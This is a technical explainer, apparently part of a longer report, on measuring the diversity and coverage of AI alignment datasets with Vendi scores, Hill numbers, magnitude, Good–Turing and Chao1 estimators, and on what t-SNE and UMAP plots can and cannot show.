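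At order 2, the Leinster–Cobbold number is one divided by the average similarity, while the Vendi score is one divided by the average *squared* similarity. Squaring turns 0.8 into 0.64, so the prompts count as less alike and the Vendi score is 1.22. More generally, the Leinster–Cobbold number depends only on how similar each example is to the rest on average, but the Vendi score also depends on the pattern of similarities, as can be seen in larger collections.

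| Equally weighted examples | Leinster–Cobbold, *q* = 1 | Vendi, *q* = 1 | Vendi, *q* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompts, similarity 0.8 | 1.11 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| 100 paraphrases, every pair 0.8 | 1.25 | 4.09 | 1.55 |
| 1,000 paraphrases, every pair 0.8 | 1.25 | 6.55 | 1.56 |
| Fraud only in chat, harassment only in agent tasks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fraud and harassment, each in both settings | 2 | 2.83 | 2.67 |

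The last two rows use the similarity rule from Friedman and Dieng's toy examples, which gives 1 to pairs that match on two features, 0.5 to pairs that match on one, and 0 to the rest. Both rows have the same average similarity and therefore the same Leinster–Cobbold number, but the Vendi score is higher when the type of harm and the setting vary independently. This is an advantage for alignment data, because a model trained on examples of fraud only in chat can't learn from them whether the topic or the setting calls for the refusal.

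The paraphrases show the opposite weakness. The order-1 Vendi score counts 1,000 versions of a single request as more than six requests, because each version differs slightly from the others in its own way and the score adds up these small differences.

Averages can also hide duplicates. Friedman and Dieng scored 2,500 molecules produced by a hidden Markov model, a simple statistical generator. Their average-difference measure, which is Rao's entropy with equal weights, was higher for the generated molecules (0.871) than for the real ones the model imitated (0.855). The Vendi score was lower for the generated molecules, at 250.9 compared with 403.9. When they examined 250 of the generated molecules, they found clusters of exact duplicates. Converting Rao's entropy to an effective number would not have exposed these duplicates, since it gives 7.8 for the generated molecules and 6.9 for the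 real ones. The 2,500 molecules form over three million pairs, and the many unrelated pairs outweigh the duplicates in the average.

### Which orders respond to rare items and duplicates

Pasarkar and Dieng put the eigenvalues into the Hill formula to get a Vendi score for every order:

VS_q = (Σ λ_i^q)^(1/(1 − q))

As with Hill numbers, a low *q* gives more weight to rare items. In a toy collection with four classes, some very rare, the score was about 3 at *q* = 1 and close to 4 at lower values of *q*.

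However, the lowest orders are not always the best at detecting rare items. Pasarkar and Dieng simulated a small molecule that takes a left-handed shape about 1% of the time, then removed every left-handed sample. The score changed markedly at *q* = 0.5 and *q* = 1 but hardly at all at very low or very high orders. They conclude that very low orders detect rare classes only when the members of each class vary little. Very low orders could likewise miss a rare harm in a text dataset where no two fraud prompts are alike.

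For duplicates, Pasarkar and Dieng recommend infinite order, where the score is one divided by the largest eigenvalue. Replacing half of 100 wholly distinct prompts with copies of a single new prompt lowers the score from 100 to 51 at *q* = 0, to 14.1 at *q* = 1 and to 2 at infinite order. In their study of 40 image generators, those with high infinite-order scores tended to produce images close to their training data, and the paper explains this by saying that these generators produce many duplicates. The correlation may be sound, but duplication does not explain it, because a large group of duplicates lowers the score.

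High-order Vendi scores can also miss duplicates. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, copies of one virus sequence gradually took over a varied population, and only the low-order score fell consistently. This is probably because the sequences were already very similar, so the largest eigenvalue mostly reflected what they all shared and new copies barely changed it. Prompts that share a long system message could have the same effect.

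Nielsen and colleagues also warn against removing near-duplicates before measuring, a common practice in their field, because it skews the score. For an alignment dataset, it makes sense to score the version that the model will train on, after any deduplication done for training.

### Choosing an embedding

The choice of embedding determines which differences a diversity score can detect. Friedman and Dieng compared two image generators, DenseFlow and VDVAE, trained on the same photographs. DenseFlow scored higher (13.55 to 12.87) when they measured similarity with an image classifier's embeddings, but lower (2.94 to 3.34) when they used raw pixels. The classifier's embeddings capture something like a picture's subject, while the pixels capture mainly light and colour.

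Text embeddings made for the same purpose give similar results more often. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) recalculated Vendi scores for one model's answers with five text embedding models, and the main conclusions about which methods gave more varied answers held under all five. But Su and colleagues found that mean pairwise distance detected how many topics a text collection covered reasonably well with one large embedding model and poorly with another of similar size. As expected, scores based on an embedding model trained to capture writing style did not track variety of meaning.

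The result also depends on what the developer embeds. For the same 73 websites, *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) got an order-2 Vendi score of 12.0 from images of the full pages but 16.3 from images of only the top part. In an alignment dataset, the developer can embed the prompt, the response or both. The word statistics for WildGuardMix showed that varied prompts can hide repetitive responses.

### Choosing a similarity function and its scale

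Friedman and Dieng scored the diversity of sets of five captions that different people had written for the same image. When they defined similarity as overlap in word sequences, the average score was 4.88 out of 5, meaning the captions counted as almost completely distinct. A similarity function based on meaning would presumably give a much lower score, because all five captions describe the same picture.

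Many similarity functions also have a scale. A common way to turn a distance δ into a similarity is *z* = e^(−*u*δ), where the user chooses *u*. If *u* = 1 gives two prompts a similarity of 0.8, then *u* = 10 gives 0.11 and *u* = 0.1 gives 0.98. The Vendi score of the two prompts is 1.99 at *u* = 10 and 1.06 at *u* = 0.1, and the Leinster–Cobbold number is 1.81 and 1.01. An unscrupulous developer could therefore choose *u* to report nearly any diversity between these extremes.

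*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) scored the diversity of groups of five language models. Its scale for similarity of meaning made all the models look nearly identical, so the cut-off scores for even the 200 most diverse groups were only 1.010 to 1.020 out of a possible 5. The paper therefore uses each score only to rank groups within the same measure. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (Ospanov and Farnia, 2024) shows the opposite error. Redundant photographs counted as distinct when similarity was measured with a narrow Gaussian function, which falls off quickly with distance.

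Cosine similarity has no scale to set, but the score cannot exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding, because that number limits how many eigenvalues can be nonzero. With the 384-dimensional embeddings that Su and colleagues used for their main tests, a dataset of a million unrelated prompts could score at most 384.

### Sample size

Vendi scores tend to rise as a sample grows. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) proves that the expected logarithm of the score increases with the number of independent samples from the same source. A small sample therefore tends to understate the diversity of its source, and a small dataset can look less diverse than a large one even when both come from the same source.

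Ospanov and Farnia's measurements show how much this can matter. They scored images made by two generators from the same set of captions.

| Images | DALL-E 3, *q* = 1 | SDXL, *q* = 1 | DALL-E 3, *q* = 2 | SDXL, *q* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 239.9 | 187.2 | 13.47 | 10.65 |
| 4,000 | 315.4 | 236.5 | 13.51 | 10.70 |
| 8,000 | 392.4 | 289.1 | 13.56 | 10.71 |

DALL-E 3 scores higher than SDXL at every equal sample size, but comparing 2,000 of its images with 8,000 from SDXL at *q* = 1 would wrongly rank SDXL higher. The order-2 score changes little with sample size, and Ospanov and Farnia prove that scores of order 2 and above converge at a rate that does not depend on the similarity function. However, order 2 gives little weight to rare items.

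The order-1 score levels off at smaller sample sizes with some similarity functions than with others. With cosine similarity and 768-dimensional embeddings, it had almost stopped rising at 5,000 photographs, but with a Gaussian similarity function it was still rising considerably at 20,000. Ospanov and Farnia saw the same contrast in paragraphs that GPT-4 had written about 100 countries.

The simplest remedy is to compare samples of equal size. Nielsen and colleagues had from a few hundred to tens of thousands of virus sequences a week, so they scored random subsets of 100 and averaged the results. Repeated subsets can also show how uncertain a score is. In *One Tool, One Taste?*, random subsets of 66 of the 73 websites gave an interval of 11.0 to 12.8 around the score of 12.0. A jackknife, which leaves out one site at a time, gave a much wider interval of 9.1 to 15.0. The paper avoids the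 ordinary bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the same size with replacement, because repeated items lower the score.

### Scoring large datasets

A similarity table for the 1.8 million prompts that Neuwinger and colleagues produced would have more than three trillion entries. Computing its eigenvalues would be impractical because the work grows with the cube of the number of examples. In Ospanov and Farnia's tests, the full calculation took 97 seconds for 10,000 examples and 1,868 seconds for 30,000.

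Cosine similarity allows an exact shortcut for computing the Vendi score. Let *X* be the table of embeddings, with one row of length 1 per example and *d* columns. The similarity table *XX*ᵀ has *n* rows and columns, but *X*ᵀ*X* has the same nonzero eigenvalues and only *d* rows and columns. For 384-dimensional embeddings, the calculation therefore uses a 384-by-384 table, however many examples there are. Su and colleagues found that computing the Vendi score of 10,000 texts took roughly a third of a second, about 3% as long as computing mean pairwise distance.

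Other similarity functions require approximations. The Nyström method reconstructs the similarity table from a random selection of its rows, and FKEA approximates a Gaussian or similar function with a limited number of random waves. For 70,000 examples, Nyström took 164 seconds and FKEA took 124. Ospanov and Farnia show that both methods estimate a truncated score, which keeps only the largest eigenvalues and spreads the remaining weight evenly over them. For 8,000 DALL-E 3 images, the full score was 392, the Nyström estimate was 357 and the FKEA estimate was 330. An approximate score for one dataset is therefore not comparable with an exact score for another.

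### Magnitude and DCScore

In *Metric Space Magnitude for Evaluating the Diversity of Latent Representations*, Limbeck, Andreeva and colleagues (2023) object that the Vendi score changes when someone adds an exact copy of an example. Two completely distinct prompts score 2, but adding a copy of one lowers the score to 1.89. They want a measure that ignores copies and never falls when the data grows.

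Their alternative is magnitude, a quantity from geometry. To calculate it, they convert each distance δ to a similarity e^(−δ), invert the similarity table, and add up all the entries of the inverse. For two prompts with a similarity of 0.8, the result is 2/(1 + 0.8) = 1.11, the same as the Leinster–Cobbold number. To avoid choosing one scale, Limbeck and colleagues multiply all the distances by a factor *t*, calculate magnitude for a range of values of *t*, and measure the area under the curve. The range ends near the value of *t* where magnitude reaches 95% of the number of examples. When they compare several datasets, they use the median of these endpoints, so a dataset's score depends partly on which others are in the comparison.

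Magnitude ignores copies, which suits a developer who wants to know what a dataset contains, but not one who worries about balance, because 900 copies of a fraud prompt affect training without affecting magnitude. Magnitude is also slow to compute. In tests by Su and colleagues, the area under the magnitude curve took 109 times as long to compute as mean pairwise distance.

DCScore, which Yuchang Zhu and others presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, treats diversity as a classification problem. As Su and colleagues describe it, each example is its own class, and the score adds up the probabilities of assigning each example to the right class:

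DCScore = Σ_i exp(*K*_ii/τ) / Σ_j exp(*K*_ij/τ)

If examples are easy to confuse, these probabilities are low. The temperature τ determines how small a difference counts. In principle the score runs from 1 to *n*, but with cosine similarity it gets close to *n* only if τ is small. At τ = 1, the value Su and colleagues used, two prompts whose embeddings are at right angles score 1.46 instead of 2, and 1,000 such prompts score 2.7. DCScore can still rank datasets of the same size at this setting, but it doesn't measure the number of distinct examples.

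### How well the measures rank known datasets

Su and colleagues tested all 21 measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They controlled each collection's diversity by varying the number of topics from 10 to 50, the balance between topics, or the number of broader fields that 50 topics came from. They then scored each measure on how well it ranked five collections by diversity, with 1 for a perfect ranking. One of the researchers checked 750 sentences and found that 17.9% did not fit their assigned topic, but this noise was similar across the collections.

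Averaged over the three tests, the order-1 Vendi score reached 0.77. Mean pairwise distance did worse, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. Graph Entropy did best, at 0.88. It takes each example's distances to all the others, calculates how evenly they are spread, and adds up the results. But it grows with the size of the dataset and is not an effective number, so it can rank equally large datasets but can't measure how much more diverse one is than another. Its lead also depends on the embedding. On the test with broader fields, its result fell from 0.80 to 0.50 when Su and colleagues switched to a larger embedding model. That test was the hardest for the measures as a group, even though the main reason to use similarity is to recognize how different topics are from one another.

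## How much of its source has a dataset missed?

An alignment dataset is usually a sample from a larger source, such as a language model that could write more prompts or a forum with more posts than were collected. The measures described so far cover only the examples in the dataset. Ecologists also estimate what a sample has missed, relying mainly on the species that appear in it only once or twice.

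### Why larger samples show more kinds

Suppose a model writes about forged prescriptions once in every 1,000 prompts. The chance that a sample of *n* prompts includes the topic at least once is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 10% for 100 prompts, 63% for 1,000 and 99% for 5,000. Adding up these chances for every kind gives the expected number of kinds in the sample:

S(*n*) = Σ (1 − (1 − *p*_i)^n)

The larger of two samples from one source will usually contain more kinds. *Rarefaction and extrapolation with Hill numbers* (Chao, Gotelli and colleagues, 2014) points out that Hill numbers of every order have this bias, although it weakens as *q* rises.

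Rarefaction corrects for size by calculating how many kinds the larger dataset would show if it were as small as the other one. A developer can draw many random subsets of *m* examples and average the counts, or use an exact formula:

S(*m*) = S_obs − Σ C(*n* − *x*_i, *m*) / C(*n*, *m*)

Here S_obs is the number of kinds in the full dataset, *x*_i is the number of examples of kind *i*, and C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Each fraction is the probability that the subset misses kind *i*. The fraud-heavy dataset has 910 prompts about fraud and ten about each of nine other harms. A random subset of 100 prompts has a 65% chance of including any given rare harm, so it covers 6.9 harms on average. A separate dataset of 100 prompts that covers eight harms is richer for its size, even though it has fewer harms in total.

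### Equal size or equal coverage

Comparing samples of equal size tends to understate how much two sources differ in diversity. Suppose generator A writes about 100 equally common topics and generator B about 200. On average, 100 prompts from A cover 63 topics and 100 prompts from B cover 79. B has twice as many topics but appears to have only 24% more, because 100 prompts cover a smaller share of B's topics.

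Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, compare samples that are equally complete instead. They measure completeness by sample coverage, the share of the source's probability that belongs to kinds already seen. The 100 prompts from A have a sample coverage of 63%. About 200 prompts from B have the same coverage, and they contain 127 topics, twice as many as A's. Comparing samples at equal coverage therefore respects the replication principle, unlike comparing them at equal size.

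The choice made a large difference for beetles that an ecologist had collected at two forest sites.

| Comparison | Second-growth forest | Old-growth forest | Old-growth ÷ second-growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All beetles | 140 species from 976 beetles | 112 species from 237 beetles | 0.80 |
| Equal size | 70 species from 237 beetles | 112 species from 237 beetles | 1.60 |
| Equal coverage (65%) | 31 species from 56 beetles | 112 species from 237 beetles | 3.58 |

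The raw counts rank the sites in the wrong order. The other two rows both give the right order but measure different things. A developer who can use only 1,000 training examples may care most about how many kinds a fixed number of examples will contain. Equal coverage is the better basis for comparing the generators, although the result still depends on the level of coverage. At 55% coverage, for example, the ratio for the beetles is 2.56.

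### Estimating sample coverage

Sample coverage depends on the source's true probabilities, which nobody knows. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate it while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, give Good's intuitive argument for the method. Imagine that a developer has tagged *n* prompts by topic and now tags one more. If its tag is new, that tag occurs exactly once among the *n* + 1 prompts. The order of the prompts doesn't matter, so the chance that the last one has a tag of this sort is simply the share of prompts whose tag occurs once. Writing *f*₁ for the number of tags that occur once, the chance that the next prompt has a new tag is about *f*₁/*n*, and

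sample coverage ≈ 1 − *f*₁/*n*

Suppose 1,000 prompts have 250 different tags, of which 60 occur once and 20 occur twice. The next prompt has about a 6% chance of having a new tag, so sample coverage is about 94%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound on this estimate's error that holds for independent samples from any source. For 1,000 samples, there is at least a 95% chance that the error is below 16 percentage points, so the true coverage could be as low as 78%. The error is usually much smaller, because the bound has to cover even the worst-case source.

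### Estimating the number of unseen kinds

A dataset with a sample coverage of 94% can contain far fewer than 94% of the tags. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data* describes a hypothetical community where three species make up 50%, 30% and 15% of the individuals, and 100 others make up 0.05% each. A sample of three individuals, one from each common species, would have a true coverage of 95% but miss 100 of the 103 species.

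*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) estimates how many distinct meanings a model's answers have, but it conflates the two ideas. It defines sample coverage as the fraction of all categories that have been observed, and one of its estimators divides the number of observed categories by the Good–Turing figure. For the tagged prompts, this gives 250/0.94 ≈ 266 tags, 16 of them unseen. The calculation is valid only if all tags are equally common.

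The Chao1 estimator avoids that assumption by settling for a lower bound:

unseen kinds ≥ ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

where *f*₂ is the number of kinds that occur twice. For the tagged prompts the bound is 0.999 × 60² / 40, or about 90 unseen tags. The source therefore has at least about 340 tags, and the dataset contains at most about 74% of them.

*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) shows where the bound comes from. An argument like Good's puts the chance that the next prompt repeats one of the 60 tags seen once at about 2*f*₂/*n*, or 4%, so those tags have an average probability of 0.067% each. Tags that never appeared should be no more common than that, on average. Since the unseen tags have a total probability of 6%, there must be at least 6/0.067 ≈ 90 of them. The true number is close to 90 if they are as common as the tags seen once, but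 it could be in the thousands if they are much rarer.

We can use the same reasoning to estimate how many more prompts it would take to find the missing tags. By Chao and Colwell's formulas, about 1,040 more should reveal half of the 90, but finding them all would take about 10,900. The second figure is only a rough guide, because experience suggests that richness estimates are unreliable beyond double the original sample size.

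### What data preparation does to the estimates

Both estimates assume that the tags are correct and that every example is an independent random draw from one unchanging source. Preparing an alignment dataset often breaks these assumptions by changing the counts of rare kinds that the estimates use. Every row of the table below has the same source.

| Preparation | Prompts | Tags seen once | Tags seen twice | Estimated coverage | Unseen tags, at least |
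|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 60 | 20 | 94% | 90 |
| Tagger invents a new name for 20 prompts on common topics | 1,000 | 80 | 20 | 92% | 160 |
| Deduplication removes 400 prompts, including one from each of ten pairs | 600 | 70 | 10 | 88% | 245 |
| Filter removes tags with only one prompt | 940 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Quota of ten prompts for each of 100 tags | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

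Tagging errors can inflate the estimated number of kinds in a source, because a misnamed kind usually looks like a rare one. Chiu and Chao studied viral DNA from pig faeces, where 8,025 of 8,833 apparent kinds occurred only once, many of them through sequencing errors. The Chao1 estimate of the total was 62,057 kinds. It fell to 10,261 when they estimated the true number of singletons from the kinds that occurred two, three and four times. A language model that tags one phishing prompt "phishing" and another "password theft by email" could inflate the estimate in the same way. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which studies text that models generate, treats its estimates of the unseen share as upper bounds because its clustering leaves some paraphrases separate.

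Deduplication can make a thorough sample look incomplete. It mostly removes examples of common kinds, which lowers *n*, and it can leave only one example of a kind that was seen twice. Wang and colleagues discarded most of the requests they had collected for STAR-1 as near-duplicates, so we would learn little about the sources from Good–Turing estimates based on the shorter list. Estimating what a source still holds requires the counts from before deduplication, though a diversity score does not.

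Filters that remove rare kinds can make a dataset look more complete than it is. Standard software for reading microbial DNA discards sequences that occur only once, because it cannot tell them from errors. Deng, Umbach and Neufeld (2024), in *Nonparametric richness estimators Chao1 and ACE must not be used*, object that many biologists then apply Chao1 to the remaining sequences, which makes the estimate meaningless. *Richness estimation in microbiome data obtained from denoising pipelines* found that rarefaction curves also level off early under such software, which makes a sample look complete. A filter that judges each prompt independently does less harm, because the surviving prompts are still a random sample, though only of the source's prompts that would pass the filter.

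Coverage estimates need counts that come from random sampling, but quotas fix those counts in advance. If the quotas apply only to broad categories and the prompts within each category are drawn at random, a developer can still estimate coverage for each category and average the results, weighted by each category's share of the source. This doesn't work if every tag has a quota, because then none of the tag counts are random.

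Both estimators can be used on model-written text if the draws are independent, as they are when a developer sends the same instruction to a model many times, each time in a fresh conversation. Twenty prompts written in one reply are not independent, because a model tends to avoid repeating itself within a reply. It is safer to treat each reply as one sampling unit and count the replies in which a tag appears. Chao and Colwell provide versions of both estimators for such counts. Changing the instruction halfway through creates a second source, and the pooled counts don't show what either instruction would produce next.

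The source must also be much larger than the sample. Suppose the 1,000 tagged prompts are a random half of a finished dataset of 2,000. Chao and Colwell's correction for sampling without replacement lowers the bound on unseen tags from 90 to 36, because only 1,000 other prompts could contain them.

### Results outside ecology

Statisticians have long applied these methods to text. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts that in 1976 they used the rare words in Shakespeare's works to estimate that he knew at least 35,000 words that don't appear in them.

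In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied these estimators to fuzzing, a form of software testing that feeds huge numbers of generated inputs into a program to expose faults. Böhme treats each input as an individual animal and the path it takes through the code as its species, so the share of inputs whose path occurred only once estimates the chance that the next input will take a new path. If testing has found no vulnerability, this chance is also an upper bound on the probability that the next input will expose one. Böhme tested the estimators on six programs, with a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing. Their bias was reasonably low, and they became more accurate as testing went on.

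This is encouraging for alignment data because the fuzzer did not sample independently. It chose new inputs based on the results of earlier ones, much as a developer might show a generator its most novel prompts and ask for more. However, results from six programs and one fuzzer don't establish that the estimators would work under every kind of feedback.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, estimated how many mathematical theorems language models can name. They asked each model thousands of times for lists of theorems, checked the names against reference works, merged different names for the same theorem, and used a smoothed version of Good–Turing to predict how many more would appear. GPT-3.5 named more theorems than GPT-4o (868 against 702), but its estimated total was lower (1,064 against 1,189). The paper's summary gives 20–50% as the share of their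 knowledge that models typically express, but its figures for theorems range from 19% to 84% across nine models.

The totals are uncertain because they are predictions for 100 times as many queries, and ecologists consider such predictions reliable only up to twice the original number. The calculation also treats each name in a list of twenty as an independent observation, which is unlikely to be true.

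### Sample coverage is not coverage of use

Even a perfect estimate of sample coverage describes only the source. Suppose a developer uses a model to generate harmful requests that chatbot users might type, and the model never writes a scenario in which an AI agent uses tools. After 100,000 prompts, only 50 tags have occurred exactly once, so sample coverage is 99.95%. The developer then deploys the trained model as an agent, where 40% of situations involve tools. If nothing in the dataset resembles those situations, coverage of use is at most 60%, and another million prompts from the same generator would not raise it. The safety training of Claude 4 had this kind of gap.

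Sample coverage adds up the source probabilities of the kinds in the dataset, while coverage of use adds up their probabilities in deployment. The rare tags in a sample give information only about the source. Chao and Colwell exclude species that cannot be detected from the total they estimate, so a Chao1 estimate for this generator would not count the missing tool-use scenarios either. Smaller mismatches also matter, since a request that the generator writes once in 10,000 prompts might make up 5% of real use.

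The obvious remedy is to sample from deployment. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) proposes estimating the share of deployment that falls in states with too few training examples. For wearable sensors that recognize physical activities, it found that about 95% of the probability lay in finely defined states with fewer than five examples. The figure was similar for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. Both figures depend heavily on how finely one divides the states. They also treat the collected data as a random sample of deployment, which may be reasonable for hospital records but not for prompts from a generator.

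Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, allow the test data to differ from deployment if the difference is known. They weight each newly discovered type of failure by how common its task is in deployment, divided by how common that task is in the test data. This ratio must have an upper limit, and it has none for a generator that never writes tool-use scenarios, because the calculation would divide by zero.

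An ordinary confidence limit is valid only at a sample size fixed in advance, so someone who checks the estimate repeatedly while collecting data and stops as soon as it looks good may be stopping on a lucky fluctuation. Li, Hays and colleagues derive a limit that holds at every step. They tested it on records of real coding agents, in which a language model had identified 538 types of failure. At most about 21% of the sessions contained any failure, but it still took 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of finding a new type in the next session was below 10%.

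## What can a t-SNE or UMAP plot show about diversity?

Papers on safety datasets offer scatter plots as evidence of diversity, but these plots reduce hundreds of dimensions to two and so lose information. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues tried six projection methods on 768-dimensional embeddings of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia. Principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, produced a blur, because the best two directions hold only 6.6% of the variance. t-SNE and UMAP produced many separate clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics. These two methods keep each example near its nearest neighbours and largely disregard longer distances.

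### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE, which Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008, starts in the original space. For each example *i*, it turns the distances *d*_ij to all the other examples into probabilities:

*p*_j|i = exp(−*d*_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−*d*_ik² / 2σ_i²)

The closer *j* is to *i*, the higher the probability, and the probabilities for each *i* add up to 1. The bandwidth σ_i controls how fast the probabilities fall with distance. Suppose the dataset has only three other examples, at distances of 1, 2 and 3 from *i*. With σ_i = 1, their probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01.

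The user sets the bandwidths indirectly by choosing a perplexity, often about 30. Perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy of these probabilities in bits. It is a Hill number of order 1 and gives the effective number of neighbours, which is 1.72 in the example. For each point, t-SNE searches for the bandwidth that gives the chosen perplexity. It then averages the two directions for each pair of points and divides by *n*, so that *P*_ij = (*p*_j|i + *p*_i|j) / (2*n*).

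The dots in the picture have their own probabilities, based on the distance *r*_ij between them:

*Q*_ij = (1 + *r*_ij²)⁻¹ / Σ_k≠l (1 + *r*_kl²)⁻¹

This curve has a heavy tail. At a distance of 3, (1 + *r*²)⁻¹ is still 0.1, while the bell curve exp(−*r*²) would have fallen to 0.0001. The heavy tail helps with the crowding problem, which is that a plane has less room than a high-dimensional space for points that are far from one another. A 384-dimensional space can hold 385 points that are all equally far apart, but a plane can hold only three. The heavy tail lets t-SNE draw moderately distant examples much further apart than they really are, which leaves room for the close neighbours.

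Finally, t-SNE moves the dots to reduce the loss

KL = Σ *P*_ij log(*P*_ij / *Q*_ij)

The loss mainly penalizes drawing true neighbours far apart. A pair with *P* = 0.01 and *Q* = 0.0001 adds 0.046 to the loss, whereas a pair with those values reversed changes it by only −0.0005. In effect, neighbours attract each other while all dots repel each other, until the forces balance. Many layouts can balance these forces, and t-SNE may stop at one that doesn't have the lowest loss.

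### What UMAP does differently

UMAP follows the same plan with other formulas, which Narayan, Berger and Cho (2021), in *Assessing Single-Cell Transcriptomic Variability through Density-Preserving Data Visualization*, set beside those of t-SNE. Its neighbour weights are

*p*_j|i = exp(−(*d*_ij − *m*_i) / γ_i)

where *m*_i is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour, so the nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1. In place of a fixed perplexity, UMAP chooses γ_i so that the weights at each point add up to a fixed total. It combines the two directions as *P*_ij = *p*_j|i + *p*_i|j − *p*_j|i *p*_i|j.

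In the picture, *Q*_ij = 1/(1 + *ar*_ij^(2*b*)), where *a* and *b* depend on how tightly the user wants the dots to pack. UMAP doesn't divide by a sum over all pairs. It treats each pair as a separate yes-or-no question and minimizes the cross-entropy:

CE = −Σ [*P*_ij log *Q*_ij + (1 − *P*_ij) log(1 − *Q*_ij)]

UMAP can adjust the layout one pair at a time, which generally makes it faster than t-SNE. According to de Bodt and colleagues, the important difference for the plot's appearance is UMAP's stronger attraction, which makes its islands smaller and denser. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated the large topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out subtopics such as individual countries.

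### Why area follows the number of examples

Suppose the three neighbours in the earlier example were ten times as far away, at distances of 10, 20 and 30. To keep the same perplexity, t-SNE has to make σ ten times as large. The ratios *d*²/2σ² don't change, so the probabilities are again 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. In UMAP, *m*_i and γ_i grow by the same factor, so its probabilities don't change either. Both methods place the dots using only these probabilities, so the plot doesn't show whether a group was tight or loose.

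Suppose a dataset contains 5,000 paraphrases of one prompt and 5,000 unrelated prompts, and the cosine similarity averages 0.8 between two paraphrases and 0 between two unrelated prompts. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance is 2(1 − cosine similarity), so a typical distance is 0.63 among the paraphrases and 1.41 among the unrelated prompts. Suppose also that the distances in the two groups differ only in scale, and that each prompt's near neighbours all belong to its own group.

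t-SNE then gives each paraphrase a bandwidth 2.24 times smaller than that of its counterpart among the unrelated prompts, and the neighbour probabilities in the two groups are identical. Swapping the groups' dots would leave the loss unchanged. The plot shows two islands, and nothing about their size or shape indicates which one is a single request. Over many runs from random starting positions, they would have the same average area. A similarity-based score has no such difficulty. The Leinster–Cobbold number of order 2 is 1.25 for the paraphrases and 5,000 for the unrelated prompts.

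Real groups never match this neatly, but Narayan and colleagues found the same tendency. t-SNE and UMAP drew simulated clouds of points at similar sizes even when their spreads differed. When the researchers took extra samples from one part of a cloud, that part grew in the plot. In their data from lung cancer patients, neutrophils, a type of immune cell, were about equally varied in the tumours and in the blood. But the dataset had 9,217 neutrophils from blood and only 2,861 from tumours, and t-SNE gave the tumour cells much less space. For the same reason, a developer who fills a fraud template with 4,000 more company names would probably see the fraud island grow.

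Narayan and colleagues propose den-SNE and densMAP, versions of t-SNE and UMAP designed to preserve differences in density. For each point, they calculate a local radius, the average squared distance to its neighbours, in both the data and the plot. They add a term to the loss that favours a correlation between the logarithms of the two radii. The table gives R², the share of the variation in local radius in the data that the plot accounts for.

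| Data | t-SNE | den-SNE | UMAP | densMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41,861 immune cells, lung cancer patients | 0.004 | 0.650 | 0.045 | 0.590 |
| 68,551 blood cells | 0.052 | 0.704 | 0.000 | 0.712 |

Changing the settings of ordinary t-SNE and UMAP on the lung cancer data never raised R² above 0.05. On the largest dataset, with 250,000 points, the new versions took only 20–30% longer to run. On a collection of handwritten digits, they drew the cluster of 1s much smaller than the others, as expected, since there are few ways to write a 1, while the ordinary methods drew all ten clusters at about the same size.

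### What the 2025 theorems prove

Earlier theorems established that t-SNE separates clusters that are round and far apart in the data. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) asked whether, conversely, separate islands in a plot imply separate clusters in the data. They measured separation with the silhouette score. For each point, *a* is its average distance to the rest of its cluster and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. The score is the average, over all points, of (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 when clusters are barely separated.

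The proofs rely on the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance doesn't change a t-SNE plot. Suppose two groups have distances of 1 within each group and 3 between them, which gives a silhouette of 0.67. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes these distances to 10.05 and 10.44, so the silhouette falls to 0.04. In the formula for *p*_j|i, the extra 100 multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by exp(−100/2σ_i²), which cancels. The second dataset therefore has exactly the same t-SNE plots as the first, even though it has almost no cluster structure.

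The first theorem generalizes this example. For any dataset divided into two or more clusters of at least two points each, and any factor ε above 0 and up to 1, there is a second dataset with the same stationary layouts at every perplexity but a silhouette ε times that of the first. A layout is stationary if the forces on the dots balance, so that t-SNE could stop there. A corollary applies to an even number of points, at least four, split into equal halves. One layout with a perfect silhouette of 1 is optimal for a series of datasets whose own silhouettes range from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

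Another theorem shows that similar data can give very different t-SNE plots. For any two layouts in which t-SNE could stop, with the same number of points and the same perplexity, there are two datasets that produce them and whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. Bergam and colleagues construct these datasets from points that are all almost equally far apart, and they prove that such data can produce every layout in which t-SNE could stop. With 200 points and differences of at most 1%, they obtained very different plots. This matters for text because distances between embeddings can be nearly uniform. In the Wikipedia test by de Bodt and colleagues, the distances were so similar that a method that tries to preserve all of them produced a blur.

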